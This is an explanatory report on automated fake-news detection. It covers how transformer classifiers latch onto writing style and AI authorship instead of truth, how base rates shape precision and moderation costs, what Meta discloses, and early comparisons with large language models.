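In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads a false story written in excited language. Its score for "fake" exceeds its score for "real" by 2.3, with 2.0 of the difference coming from the wording and 0.3 from the claim. The probability of "fake" is then $1/(1+e^{-2.3}) = 0.91$. A calm rewrite changes the wording's contribution to −1.5 and leaves the claim's at 0.3. The difference becomes −1.2, the probability falls to 0.23, and the classifier labels the story real even though its claim is still false. The classifier may also label a true story fake if someone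 retells it in excited language. A transformer doesn't add up style and content this neatly, but nothing in its training prevents it from relying more on style than on content.

### Who wrote it, and is it true?

Whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is false are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | a reporter's accurate account of a vote | a rumour that someone invents and posts |
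| Written by a machine | an AI system's restatement of an official flood warning | a disaster that a language model made up |

*CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text on disaster posts, also considers real victims who use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar. A filter that rejected all machine-written text could block these victims' reports while letting through false rumours written by people.

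Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave an early account of the problem for classifiers in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. People may write differently when they try to deceive, but a language model's style stays much the same whether its user wants accurate or false text. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that analysing style has helped to identify who or what wrote a text and to detect misinformation by human writers, but they conclude that it is of limited use against machine-written misinformation.

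Studies of human readers have also confused whether a text is true with whether a machine wrote it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) points out that most of them offer only the answers "real" and "fake", so a machine's paraphrase of a true story counts as misinformation. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) measured the two judgements separately. Readers correctly judged the truthfulness of 65.8% of true AI-written texts and 75.1% of false ones, but recognised that a machine had written them in only 44.6% and 58.6% of cases, respectively.

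### Reversing the link between style and label

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how far classifiers rely on style when style predicts the label in training. They used seven detectors and 16 datasets, with at most 1,000 items per dataset and about as many real items as fake ones. A small version of the language model Llama 3 rewrote every item, real or fake, in opposite styles, such as positive and negative. The researchers then paired the styles with the labels and reversed the pairing for the test:

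| | Real items | Fake items |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | positive | negative |
| Test | negative | positive |

They also ran the experiment with the two rows swapped and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 16 datasets for three of the detectors. CATCH is a method designed to keep a model from relying on irrelevant features.

| What the rewriting changed | DeBERTa | BERT | CATCH |
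|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original texts) | 80.2% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment: positive or negative | 19.2% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Tone: formal or informal | 6.7% | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Word choice: simple or complex | 6.4% | 7.0% | 16.1% |
| Imagined author's age | 74.6% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| Imagined author's gender | 74.0% | 74.3% | 74.6% |

DeBERTa's accuracy was 6% because it had learned a rule that the test reversed. A classifier with no useful clues would score about 50% on these balanced datasets, so the rewritten articles still contained clues that DeBERTa used.

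A simple model gives a sense of how often it used that rule. Suppose it labels a share $q$ of the items by style alone, which is always wrong in the test, and labels the rest with its original accuracy:

$$a_{\text{test}} = (1-q)\,a_{\text{original}}.$$

For word choice, $0.064 = (1-q) \times 0.802$ gives $q = 0.92$, so style would have decided about 92% of the answers. For sentiment, the share would be about 76%.

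Training encouraged the classifier to rely on style, because style predicted the label almost every time in the rewritten training set. A classifier that ignored the added style would have an expected accuracy of about 80% on new items. Verma's audit showed that a rule based on style and a rule based on truth fit the ISOT articles equally well. Wan and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation, then used a test on which the two rules give opposite answers.

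Further results confirm that the classifiers had learned style. After training on the positive and negative versions, DeBERTa's accuracy at sorting unrelated texts by sentiment rose by up to 26.7%, although it had received no sentiment labels. On AntiVax, a set of tweets about vaccines, its test accuracy fell as training continued. Wan and colleagues then kept the AntiVax test set fixed and gave a growing share of the training items the same pairing of style and label as the test set. Accuracy rose towards 100% for the clearly recognisable styles. Accuracy on the same test items can therefore be near 0% or near 100% depending on how style and label are paired in training, and neither score measures the ability to judge truth.

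Accuracy fell sharply only when rewriting added a recognisable style that switched labels between training and testing. When Wan and colleagues trained and tested on rewritten texts without pairing style and label, scores changed only slightly. Accuracy also fell by only about six points in the age and gender conditions, where human judges could hardly tell which version was supposed to come from a young author or a woman.

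The language model may also have changed facts as it rewrote. Three experts each judged whether the two texts in 200 pairs described the same fact. Half the pairs were an original and its rewrite, and the other half were random. The experts were right 91.2% of the time on average, or about 18 errors each. If every error involved a rewrite, they judged that about 18% of the rewrites had changed the facts. That would matter when comparing close scores, but it can't explain a fall from 80% to 6%.

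Wan and colleagues also kept the encoders of BERT and DeBERTa frozen, so the exact percentages may not apply to fully fine-tuned models.

### Shortcuts without rewriting

Wan and colleagues also ran tests on the original texts. They sorted the texts by sentiment, subjective or neutral style, topic, or perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. They then paired one of these features with the labels in the training set and reversed the pairing in the test set. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, DeBERTa's accuracy was 31.0% when they used sentiment, compared with 89.7% when they trained it on a random set of the same size.

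Some of these tests were tiny because few items had the required combination of feature and label. DeBERTa labelled 26 of the 29 Pheme test items correctly before and nine after. On COCO, a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the style test had two items, so a rise from 50% to 100% means one more correct answer. Wan and colleagues ran each test five times and reported the best result, which doesn't make up for so few items. The rewriting experiments avoided this problem by using the ordinary test sets, which had about 60 to 200 items per dataset.

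They also built two datasets with very few stylistic clues. They turned questions and answers into short statements, such as "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972," and made false ones by substituting a wrong answer. Like the two opposite reports of the library vote, the true and false statements have almost the same wording apart from the answer. The detectors did only slightly better than guessing. Because the test requires factual knowledge as well as removing stylistic clues, it can't show which of these made it difficult.

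### How far did data augmentation help?

Wan and colleagues tried to remove the added styles by having a language model rewrite the texts once more, before both training and testing. They compared paraphrasing, summarising the facts, and rewriting in a neutral tone. These are DeBERTa's accuracies:

| Style that switched labels | No treatment | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
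| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |

The largest gain in the table is from 6.4% to 56.9%, a relative improvement of 783%, but 56.9% is only seven points better than guessing and 23 points below the original accuracy. The treatments removed much of the misleading style but did not restore the classifier's performance. Combining two treatments did better on AntiVax, where accuracy under changed tone reached 79.0%, but the researchers report combinations only for that dataset.

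In the age and gender conditions, where there was little style to remove, the extra rewriting lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by one to five points, possibly because the language model altered some facts. A service using this method would also have to run every incoming article through a language model before classifying it.

Changing the classifier's design helped less than treating the texts. CATCH still fell to between 15% and 17% when the texts were untreated. The study's two prompted language models lost at most about six points, but they were not trained on the paired texts, so they could not have learned the pairing.

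### A classifier trained on ordinary news

In practice, a classifier is more likely to be trained on ordinary articles and later applied to rewritten ones. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested this case in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They trained detectors on the original articles from the two parts of FakeNewsNet, then had a language model make the real test articles more negative and the fake ones more positive. SheepDog, listed in the table, is a RoBERTa-based detector that is also trained on articles rewritten in different styles.

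| Macro F1 | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, changed | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.33 | 59.82 | 74.05 | 57.96 |
| SheepDog | 89.92 | 78.44 | 77.08 | 70.64 |

RoBERTa lost 16 to 22 points, far less than the classifiers in Wan and colleagues' reversed tests, because its training had not linked an artificial style to the label. But its F1 of about 58 on GossipCop is still not far above the 50 expected from guessing between two equally large classes.

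The GossipCop result is also more reliable. Its test set has 1,584 articles, so an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so its margin is about ten points.

Rewriting may have made some of the "real" articles inaccurate. An expert compared 30 articles with their rewrites, ten for each of three tones. The neutral rewrites preserved the facts in all ten, but the negative ones did so in only seven, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. The main test used negative rewrites of all the real articles. If three in ten of these contained a changed fact, about 15% of the test set would have a doubtful label. RoBERTa can't check quotations, so these changes probably explain little of its lower score, but ten articles are too few to be sure.

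Tests by Tahmasebi and colleagues suggested that a neutral tone makes articles look real to a prompted version of Llama. The researchers had expected positive articles to look real and negative ones to look fake. Of the 267 fake GossipCop articles that Llama had correctly flagged in their original wording, it labelled 128 real after a neutral rewrite, 26 after a positive one and 34 after a negative one.

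The fine-tuned models did not all share this bias. After the GossipCop articles were rewritten in a neutral tone, SheepDog labelled about 93% of the real ones as fake, while still correctly labelling 96% of the fake ones. Its F1 fell to 39.63. A neutral tone therefore does not make every detector label articles as real. SheepDog may have reacted to other traces of the rewriting, such as phrases typical of the language model. The main experiment has the same ambiguity because it compares human-written originals with machine-written versions, which differ in both tone and authorship.

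Training on neutral rewrites helped. Tahmasebi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on neutral versions of the training articles and also neutralised each test article before classifying it. Their system, AdSent, had an F1 of 87.76 on the neutral PolitiFact articles and 78.33 on the neutral GossipCop articles. Its accuracy was between 84% and 88% on four other versions of the PolitiFact test set, in which articles imitated the style of tabloids or of CNN and the *New York Times*. But AdSent has about 8 billion parameters, while RoBERTa has 125 million. Without a Llama model fine-tuned on the original articles, we can't tell how much of AdSent's advantage over RoBERTa comes from the neutral training rather than the larger model.

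### When machines write some of the training articles

A classifier can also confuse authorship with falsity because of who wrote its training articles. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) studied this in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*. To build a dataset called GossipCop++, they collected real and fake celebrity news by human writers, then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and write fake ones. They fine-tuned base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, ALBERT and DeBERTa. The machine-written share of the fake training articles was 0%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 100%. The real training articles came from people, from ChatGPT, or half from each.

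The table shows how often RoBERTa-large gave the right label to each kind of test article.

| Real training articles | Fake training articles | Real, human | Real, ChatGPT | Fake, human | Fake, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | human | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| human | one-third ChatGPT | 77.3% | 21.5% | 80.4% | 99.6% |
| human | ChatGPT | 97.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| half ChatGPT | human | 75.9% | 97.2% | 79.9% | 20.4% |
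| half ChatGPT | half ChatGPT | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |
| ChatGPT | human | 29.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 4.4% |

The model in the third row was trained only on real articles written by people and fake ones written by ChatGPT. If tested on equal numbers of these two kinds of article, it would have an accuracy of 98.7%, and researchers might report it as an excellent fake news classifier. But it caught only 12% of the human-written fakes and labelled 80% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles as fake. Its accuracy over all four groups, weighted equally, was 57%.

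The last row shows the opposite mistake. All the machine-written text in the model's training data was labelled real, so the model classified almost every fake article by ChatGPT as real and most of the real articles by people as fake.

The model in the third row used more than authorship to classify articles. It accepted about 20% of ChatGPT's true articles but only 0.2% of its fake ones. Su and colleagues suggest that it had learned something about factuality. Length is another possible explanation, because ChatGPT's fake articles tended to be shorter than its paraphrases of real ones.

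Training only on human-written articles worked surprisingly well. Eight of the ten models trained this way caught a larger share of ChatGPT's fakes than of the human-written ones. Su and colleagues recommend this approach when the share of machine-written news is unknown. When half the training articles in each class came from ChatGPT, RoBERTa-large's average accuracy rose from 82% to 84%, but it wrongly flagged a third of the real articles written by people.

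They also tested the models on PolitiFact++, a smaller set of political news built in the same way. RoBERTa-large, trained on human-written celebrity news, correctly labelled only 31% of the real human-written articles in this set. These articles are much longer than those in the other groups, so the length changed as well as the subject. ELECTRA-large correctly labelled 75% of the same articles but caught fewer than half of the human-written fakes. No model family was best at everything, and larger versions often did better on one group of articles but worse on another.

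The study generated articles with only one model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and each article was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Its percentages are now of historical interest, because models write differently and many people edit their drafts with AI. The warning about training data still applies, because a classifier will use authorship to predict the label whenever the two are correlated.

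### An ensemble for real, fake and AI-generated news

*Ensemble Transformer–Based Detection of Fake and AI–Generated News* (Ishraquzzaman, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) combines RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The dataset has 43,000 real, 31,000 fake and 80,000 AI-generated articles, and the ensemble reached 96.65% accuracy and an F1 of 96.66%.

The researchers' website sorts news into "real", "fake" and "AI-generated", and the ensemble appears to use the same three labels. These labels mix two separate questions, whether a story is true and whether AI wrote it. If a language model wrote an accurate summary of a court ruling and an invented report of a riot, the system could correctly label both "AI-generated" without indicating which one is true.

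AI-generated articles make up 52% of the dataset, so they strongly affect the overall accuracy. Suppose the test set has the same mix. A system that recognised every AI-generated article and called everything else real would have an accuracy of

$$\frac{80{,}000 + 43{,}000}{154{,}000} = 79.9\%,$$

without detecting a single item labelled fake. The ensemble did far better than that. Even if all its errors fell on the other 74,000 articles, it would have labelled 93.0% of them correctly. It must therefore have learned to separate the "real" and "fake" articles in this collection. The collection merges several open-source datasets, though, so the ensemble could have done this by recognising publishers or the original datasets.

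The "AI-generated" part may be easier to recognise than current AI text. Ishraquzzaman and colleagues expanded the dataset with new titles written by GPT-2, GPT-Neo and DistilGPT-2, which are small models from 2019 to 2021. Recognising their output is weak evidence that a detector can recognise text from a 2026 model.

Simpler systems came close to the ensemble's score. A random forest reached 92.49%, and a compressed DistilBERT, trained to imitate RoBERTa, reached 96.17%, half a percentage point below the ensemble.

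The present labels can't show whether the ensemble would distinguish an accurate AI-written article from a false one. To test that, researchers would need to label the 80,000 AI-generated articles as true or false. They could then report accuracy separately for true and false articles by people and by machines, as Su and colleagues did.

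## What would 98% accuracy mean in a real stream of news?

If one item in a hundred is fake, a classifier with 98% accuracy raises about two false alarms for every fake it catches. On a test set that is half fake, about 98 of every 100 items the same classifier flags are fake, because the prevalence, or share of fakes, is higher.

### From error rates to precision

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $a$ the false positive rate. A random item is both fake and flagged with probability $\pi R$, and both real and flagged with probability $(1-\pi)a$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a flagged item is fake, which is the precision:

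$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)a}.$$

A detector with 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate is 98% accurate whatever share of posts is fake. Its precision depends on that share, as the counts for a million posts show.

| Share of fakes | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
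| 10% | 98,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 200 | 19,800 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 20 | 19,980 | 5% |

In the last two rows, calling every post real would give a higher accuracy, 99% or 99.9%.

A flag is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that a post is fake by $R/a$, which is 49 here. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 49:99, so the probability rises from 1% to 33%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.11%, roughly one-eighteenth of its current rate.

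Most benchmarks are too small to establish a false positive rate that low. The COVID-19 contest's test set had 1,120 real posts. Even if a model flagged none of them, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate would be about 0.27%. At that rate, if 1% of posts were fake, the model's precision could be as low as 79%.

Combining models can lower precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and calculates their precision when 1% of images are generated. One of the single models has a precision of 0.57, while the ensemble has a precision of 0.13 and a false positive rate 9.4 times as high. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that the ensemble caught only about 6% more of the generated images. On a balanced test set, the ensemble can still look like the better detector.

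All these calculations assume that the error rates on the test set carry over to the stream, but often they don't. In the ISOT audit by Verma, the linear model's false positive rate rose to 5.5% on new subjects, while its recall was 95%. If 1% of articles in the stream were fake, those rates would give a precision of 15%.

### How much of the news is fake?

Estimates of how common fake news is run from about 0.1% to 25%, mostly because researchers count different things. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined panels that recorded what Americans watched on television and did on computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. Fake news took up 0.15% of their media time, or about 40 seconds out of 7.7 hours a day.

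Most of those hours went to entertainment and other content that nobody would run through a fake news classifier. Fake news made up about 1% of the time spent on news. That figure includes television news, which took up 54 minutes a day, compared with 9.7 minutes for online news. Dividing the 40 seconds by the online minutes alone gives about 7%, which is closer to the share a text classifier would process on a news site or feed. However, these are shares of time, and a classifier's workload depends on the number of items.

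Allen and colleagues defined fake news as anything published on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had listed. The list includes hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart, so the definition counts some accurate articles as fake. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out false stories in reliable outlets and false posts that don't link to a listed site. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term "misinformation" in research, criticises definitions based on publisher because they miss much of what people on social media tell each other directly.

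Even within one dataset, the measured share of misinformation depends heavily on how it is defined. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a later study of 13,206 links about vaccines that drew 2.7 billion views in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged received 0.3% of the views, while stories from low-credibility websites received 5.1%, or 17 times as many. Neither figure is the true share of falsehoods, because fact-checkers examine only some stories and low-credibility sites publish some accurate ones. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) also counted by source and found a similar share on Twitter, where unreliable sources made up 5.6% of exposure.

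The highest estimates come from fact-checkers who judged individual posts. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) examined 500 posts from October 2025 per platform in each of four countries: France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views. False or misleading posts made up 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 11% on X and 1% on LinkedIn.

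These percentages apply only to five contentious topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. Half of the search terms were neutral, and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Science Feedback's total also excludes abusive posts and borderline ones, which support a misleading narrative without stating a falsehood. A classifier would have to label those too, and including them would lower TikTok's share from 25% to about 19%.

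The published uncertainty range for TikTok, 22.6% to 27.5%, accounts for sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) found, in the project's first round of data, that this choice can add more uncertainty than sampling does.

The next table applies the classifier from the first example to these estimates, again with unchanged error rates.

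| Stream | How researchers identified fakes | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US media time | publisher | 0.15% | 7% |
| Vaccine links on Facebook | fact-checkers' flags | 0.3% | 13% |
| US news time, with television | publisher | 1% | 33% |
| Vaccine links on Facebook | publisher | 5.1% | 72% |
| US online news time | publisher | about 7% | 79% |
| Facebook posts on five topics | fact-checkers' judgement | 14.9% | 90% |
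| TikTok posts on five topics | fact-checkers' judgement | 25.0% | 94% |

What the precision figure measures depends on how "fake" is defined. For a classifier trained on publisher labels, the 72% for vaccine links is the share of flagged views that went to low-credibility sites, whether or not the stories were false.

The table also suggests that a platform would get fewer false alarms per catch if it first selected posts about health or elections, where fake news is more prevalent, and ran the classifier only on those. Prevalence also varies between readers. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study, cites an earlier measurement of US web browsing in 2018, in which 1% of people made 65% of visits to fake news pages.

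Counting the posts a classifier flags is a poor way to measure how common fake news is. In the example with 1% fakes, the classifier flags 3% of all posts, and it would flag 2% even if there were no fakes.

### Turning a score into a decision

A classifier's threshold should depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose that acting on a real item costs $C_a$, failing to act on a fake one costs $C_m$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an item is fake with probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_a$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_m$. Acting is cheaper when

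$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_m}.$$

If removing an honest post is ten times as bad as leaving up a fake one, a platform should remove a post only when the probability that it is fake is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

This rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 91% of the items with a score of 0.91 should really be fake. Scores that are calibrated on a balanced dataset are far too high for a stream with few fakes. If fake items look the same in both places, and so do real ones, Bayes' rule gives the correction

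$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

where $p$ and $\pi$ are the score and prevalence in the dataset, and $p'$ and $\pi'$ are the probability and prevalence in the stream. Going from 50% fakes to 1% divides the odds by 99:

| Score on balanced data | Probability of "fake" when 1% are fake |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.84 | 5% |
| 0.98 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

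A platform therefore needs a score of 0.999 to be 91% sure. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident, as BERT was in the experiment by Raza and colleagues, and may give scores that high to many items they misclassify. The formula can't correct for this, so someone has to label a sample from the actual stream and adjust the scores to match it. Verma recommends treating calibration as a main concern in such studies.

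### Removal, lower ranking and human review

Automatic removal is the most demanding use. With 1% fakes, the example classifier would delete 29,600 posts in a million, and 19,800 of them would be real. A stricter threshold improves precision but lets more fakes through.

The table compares three thresholds for an invented classifier on a million posts, of which 10,000 are fake. The middle row has the error rates used so far. The penalty is 1 point for leaving up a fake, 10 for removing a real post, and 0.05 for having a person check a post. In this example, the checkers are always right and have time for every flagged post.

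| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Cost of removing all flagged posts | Cost of checking all flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | – | – | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.05% | 92% | 8,950 | 4,325 |
| Middle | 98% | 2% | 33% | 198,200 | 1,680 |
| Loose | 99.5% | 10% | 9% | 990,050 | 5,498 |

At the middle threshold, automatic removal is about twenty times as costly as doing nothing, while human review cuts the cost by 83%. The model, posts and threshold are the same, but a false alarm deletes an honest post under automatic removal and takes a few minutes of a checker's time under human review.

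Few organisations could check 29,600 posts. Suppose a team has time for 300 a day. It will find about three fakes if it picks posts at random and about 99 if it picks from the flagged posts. If only 0.1% of posts are fake, it will find about 14 among the flagged posts, compared with an average of 0.3 at random. A classifier can therefore save a lot of work even with a precision of 5%.

However, the 99 fakes are about 1% of all the fakes in the stream, so the team should also consider how many people will see each post. Checkers who look at 19 real posts for every fake may start to trust the flags less. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns of such alarm fatigue, in which people overlook true alarms because so many others are false. If the classifier misses calmly written falsehoods, the team will rarely see any, and a new model trained on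 the team's verdicts may miss them too.

Ranking flagged posts lower falls between the other two uses. Suppose every post would otherwise get 100 views and the platform halves the views of flagged posts. At the middle threshold, fake posts lose 490,000 of their million views, and real posts lose 990,000 of their 99 million, or 1%. The fake share of all views falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

That could be acceptable if the loss were spread evenly across publishers, but a classifier that relies on style will tend to flag the same ones repeatedly. A small local paper with an unusual layout could lose half its readers on the platform even though no one had judged any of its stories false.

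### What platforms disclose

Facebook uses automated systems in all three ways. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, says that its AI can remove a post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. The AI selects posts for review based on how severe they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Other software looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules.

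Between January and June 2025, Facebook demoted fact-checked misinformation 8,982,386 times in the EU, and 78% of these demotions were automated. The category's name suggests that the software was mostly applying a human fact-checker's verdict to copies of the same post. That is much easier than judging a new article from its wording, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a text classifier would do.

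Users filed 207,579 complaints about these demotions, and Meta lifted 9,303 demotions, equal to 4.5% of the complaints. In the eight other categories, the rate was between 45% and 69%. Fact-checkers' verdicts may be more reliable than the other decisions, or they may be harder to overturn.

Appeals can't supply an error rate, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Three figures for removals of all kinds, not only misinformation, illustrate the difference:

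- Facebook restored 786,034 posts in the EU after 2.25 million complaints about removals, or 35%. The European Commission gives a similar rate, 30%, for 165 million appealed decisions across platforms.
- The restored posts are only 3.3% of the 23.8 million that Facebook removed in the period.
- According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook worldwide at the end of the first half of 2026, so about 9% of its removals were wrong.

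The third figure is the most useful because it comes from samples. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people re-examine a sample of the posts Meta acted on, and precision is the share that broke the rules.

Meta also reports its mistaken removals as a share of all content, which makes them look much rarer than they do as a share of removals. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it said that it had removed less than 1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, and less than 0.1% incorrectly. Precision on Facebook was just over 90%, so almost a tenth of removals were mistakes. The figures are consistent, since a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. But Facebook and Instagram carry hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

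Precision also takes much less work to measure than recall. In the stream with 1% fakes, checking 1,000 flagged posts would give the classifier's precision to within about three percentage points. The 200 missed fakes are among 970,400 unflagged posts, so a checker would have to read almost 5,000 unflagged posts to expect to find one fake.

Before launching a new system, Meta runs it on current posts without letting it act, records what it would have done, and has people assess the results. A test like this would resolve many of the doubts about benchmark scores. No such trial appears to have been published for an ensemble of RoBERTa, XLNet or DeBERTa, or for any similar fake news classifier, on a platform's live traffic. The European Commission notes that EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. But Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a review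 of platforms' reports on disinformation, which found that 68% of the listed actions had no measure of their outcome.

### Less automation, fewer fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automated scanning and focus it on serious violations such as terrorism and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes" (EMARKETER, *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*). By March 2026, Meta was experimenting with more advanced AI for the same work, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

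In the United States, Meta has turned to Community Notes, in which users write corrections and a note appears only if people with different political views agree on it. In September 2026, Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company suggested its work with professional fact-checkers could end. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, asked the company to keep both fact-checking and the notes.

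The notes have reached many people but cover few posts. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites Meta's figures of 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that on Instagram, notes appeared on only 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

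If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, they will lose the people who review flagged articles, and without that review a classifier with a precision of 33% or 5% is not useful. Researchers may also lose the fact-checkers' verdicts, which supply the labels for datasets such as LIAR.

### Does detection change what people see or believe?

Detecting a false post doesn't affect readers unless the platform acts on it. Investigators for Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* reported more than 300 misleading climate videos to the platforms. YouTube never answered, and TikTok restricted only a small minority. Better detection would not have helped with the rest, because people had already identified them.

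No published field trial appears to have also turned on a fake news classifier for a random group of users and measured what they later saw or believed. The vaccine study comes closest to estimating what such a system could achieve. The researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of all 13,206 links, then multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link.

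By this estimate, unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as the stories fact-checkers had flagged. Flagged stories were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. Hiding every flagged story from the start would have prevented only about 2% of the combined effect. That figure may understate what detection can do, because Facebook demotes posts that fact-checkers rate false, and the flagged stories might otherwise have spread further. The study also measured intentions after reading a headline, not actual vaccinations.

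The most-viewed link in the data was a mainstream report suggesting that a doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. According to MIT Sloan, the article said the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. A classifier that sorts articles into "real" and "fake" has no suitable label for such a story, and one trained on publisher labels would almost certainly label it real.

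## How do these classifiers compare with large language models that can search?

A large language model that can search for evidence can in principle check a claim, unlike a classifier that reads only the article. Only one study appears to have tested both on the same news data. The model that could search was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate, but there are several reasons to doubt the figures.

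### Prompting, fine-tuning and search

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have billions of weights and generate text. There are three main ways to get a verdict from one on a story such as the report of the council's vote to close the library.

1. **Prompting.** The user sends the report with an instruction such as "answer true or false", and the model writes a verdict. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples and a few-shot prompt contains some.
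2. **Fine-tuning.** Researchers train the model on labelled articles, as they do with RoBERTa. To save memory they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$ made of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.
3. **Search.** The model turns the report into search queries, opens some of the results, compares them with the report and may search again before it answers. It could find the council's minutes.

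A model that is only prompted or fine-tuned can use just the text and what it learned in training. Search adds outside evidence, and researchers can combine it with prompting or fine-tuning.

### Small models on Reddit comments

The best recent case for small fine-tuned models is *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, June 2026). The study collected 900 Reddit comments on three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, such as the claim that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. Models sorted the comments into "belief", "fact-check" and "other", with 300 in each class. Seven models did this zero-shot. RoBERTa and DistilBERT were fine-tuned on four-fifths of the comments and labelled the rest in each of five rounds, so that every comment was labelled once.

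| Model | Macro F1 | F1 on "belief" | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.007 |
| DistilBERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 10.48 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 11.82 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 | 0.24 | 42.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 8.96 |

None of these models decided what was true. PolitiFact had already done that, and the models only had to recognise how people responded.

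RoBERTa also had an advantage that the table doesn't show. It trained on 240 comments about each of the three claims, while the other models had to decide whether a comment "spreads misinformation" from a prompt that never named the claim. Under the unusual labelling rules, an angry remark about billionaires or a joke about drinking bleach could count as "belief". RoBERTa could learn this convention from its training examples, but it couldn't be inferred from the phrase "spreads misinformation".

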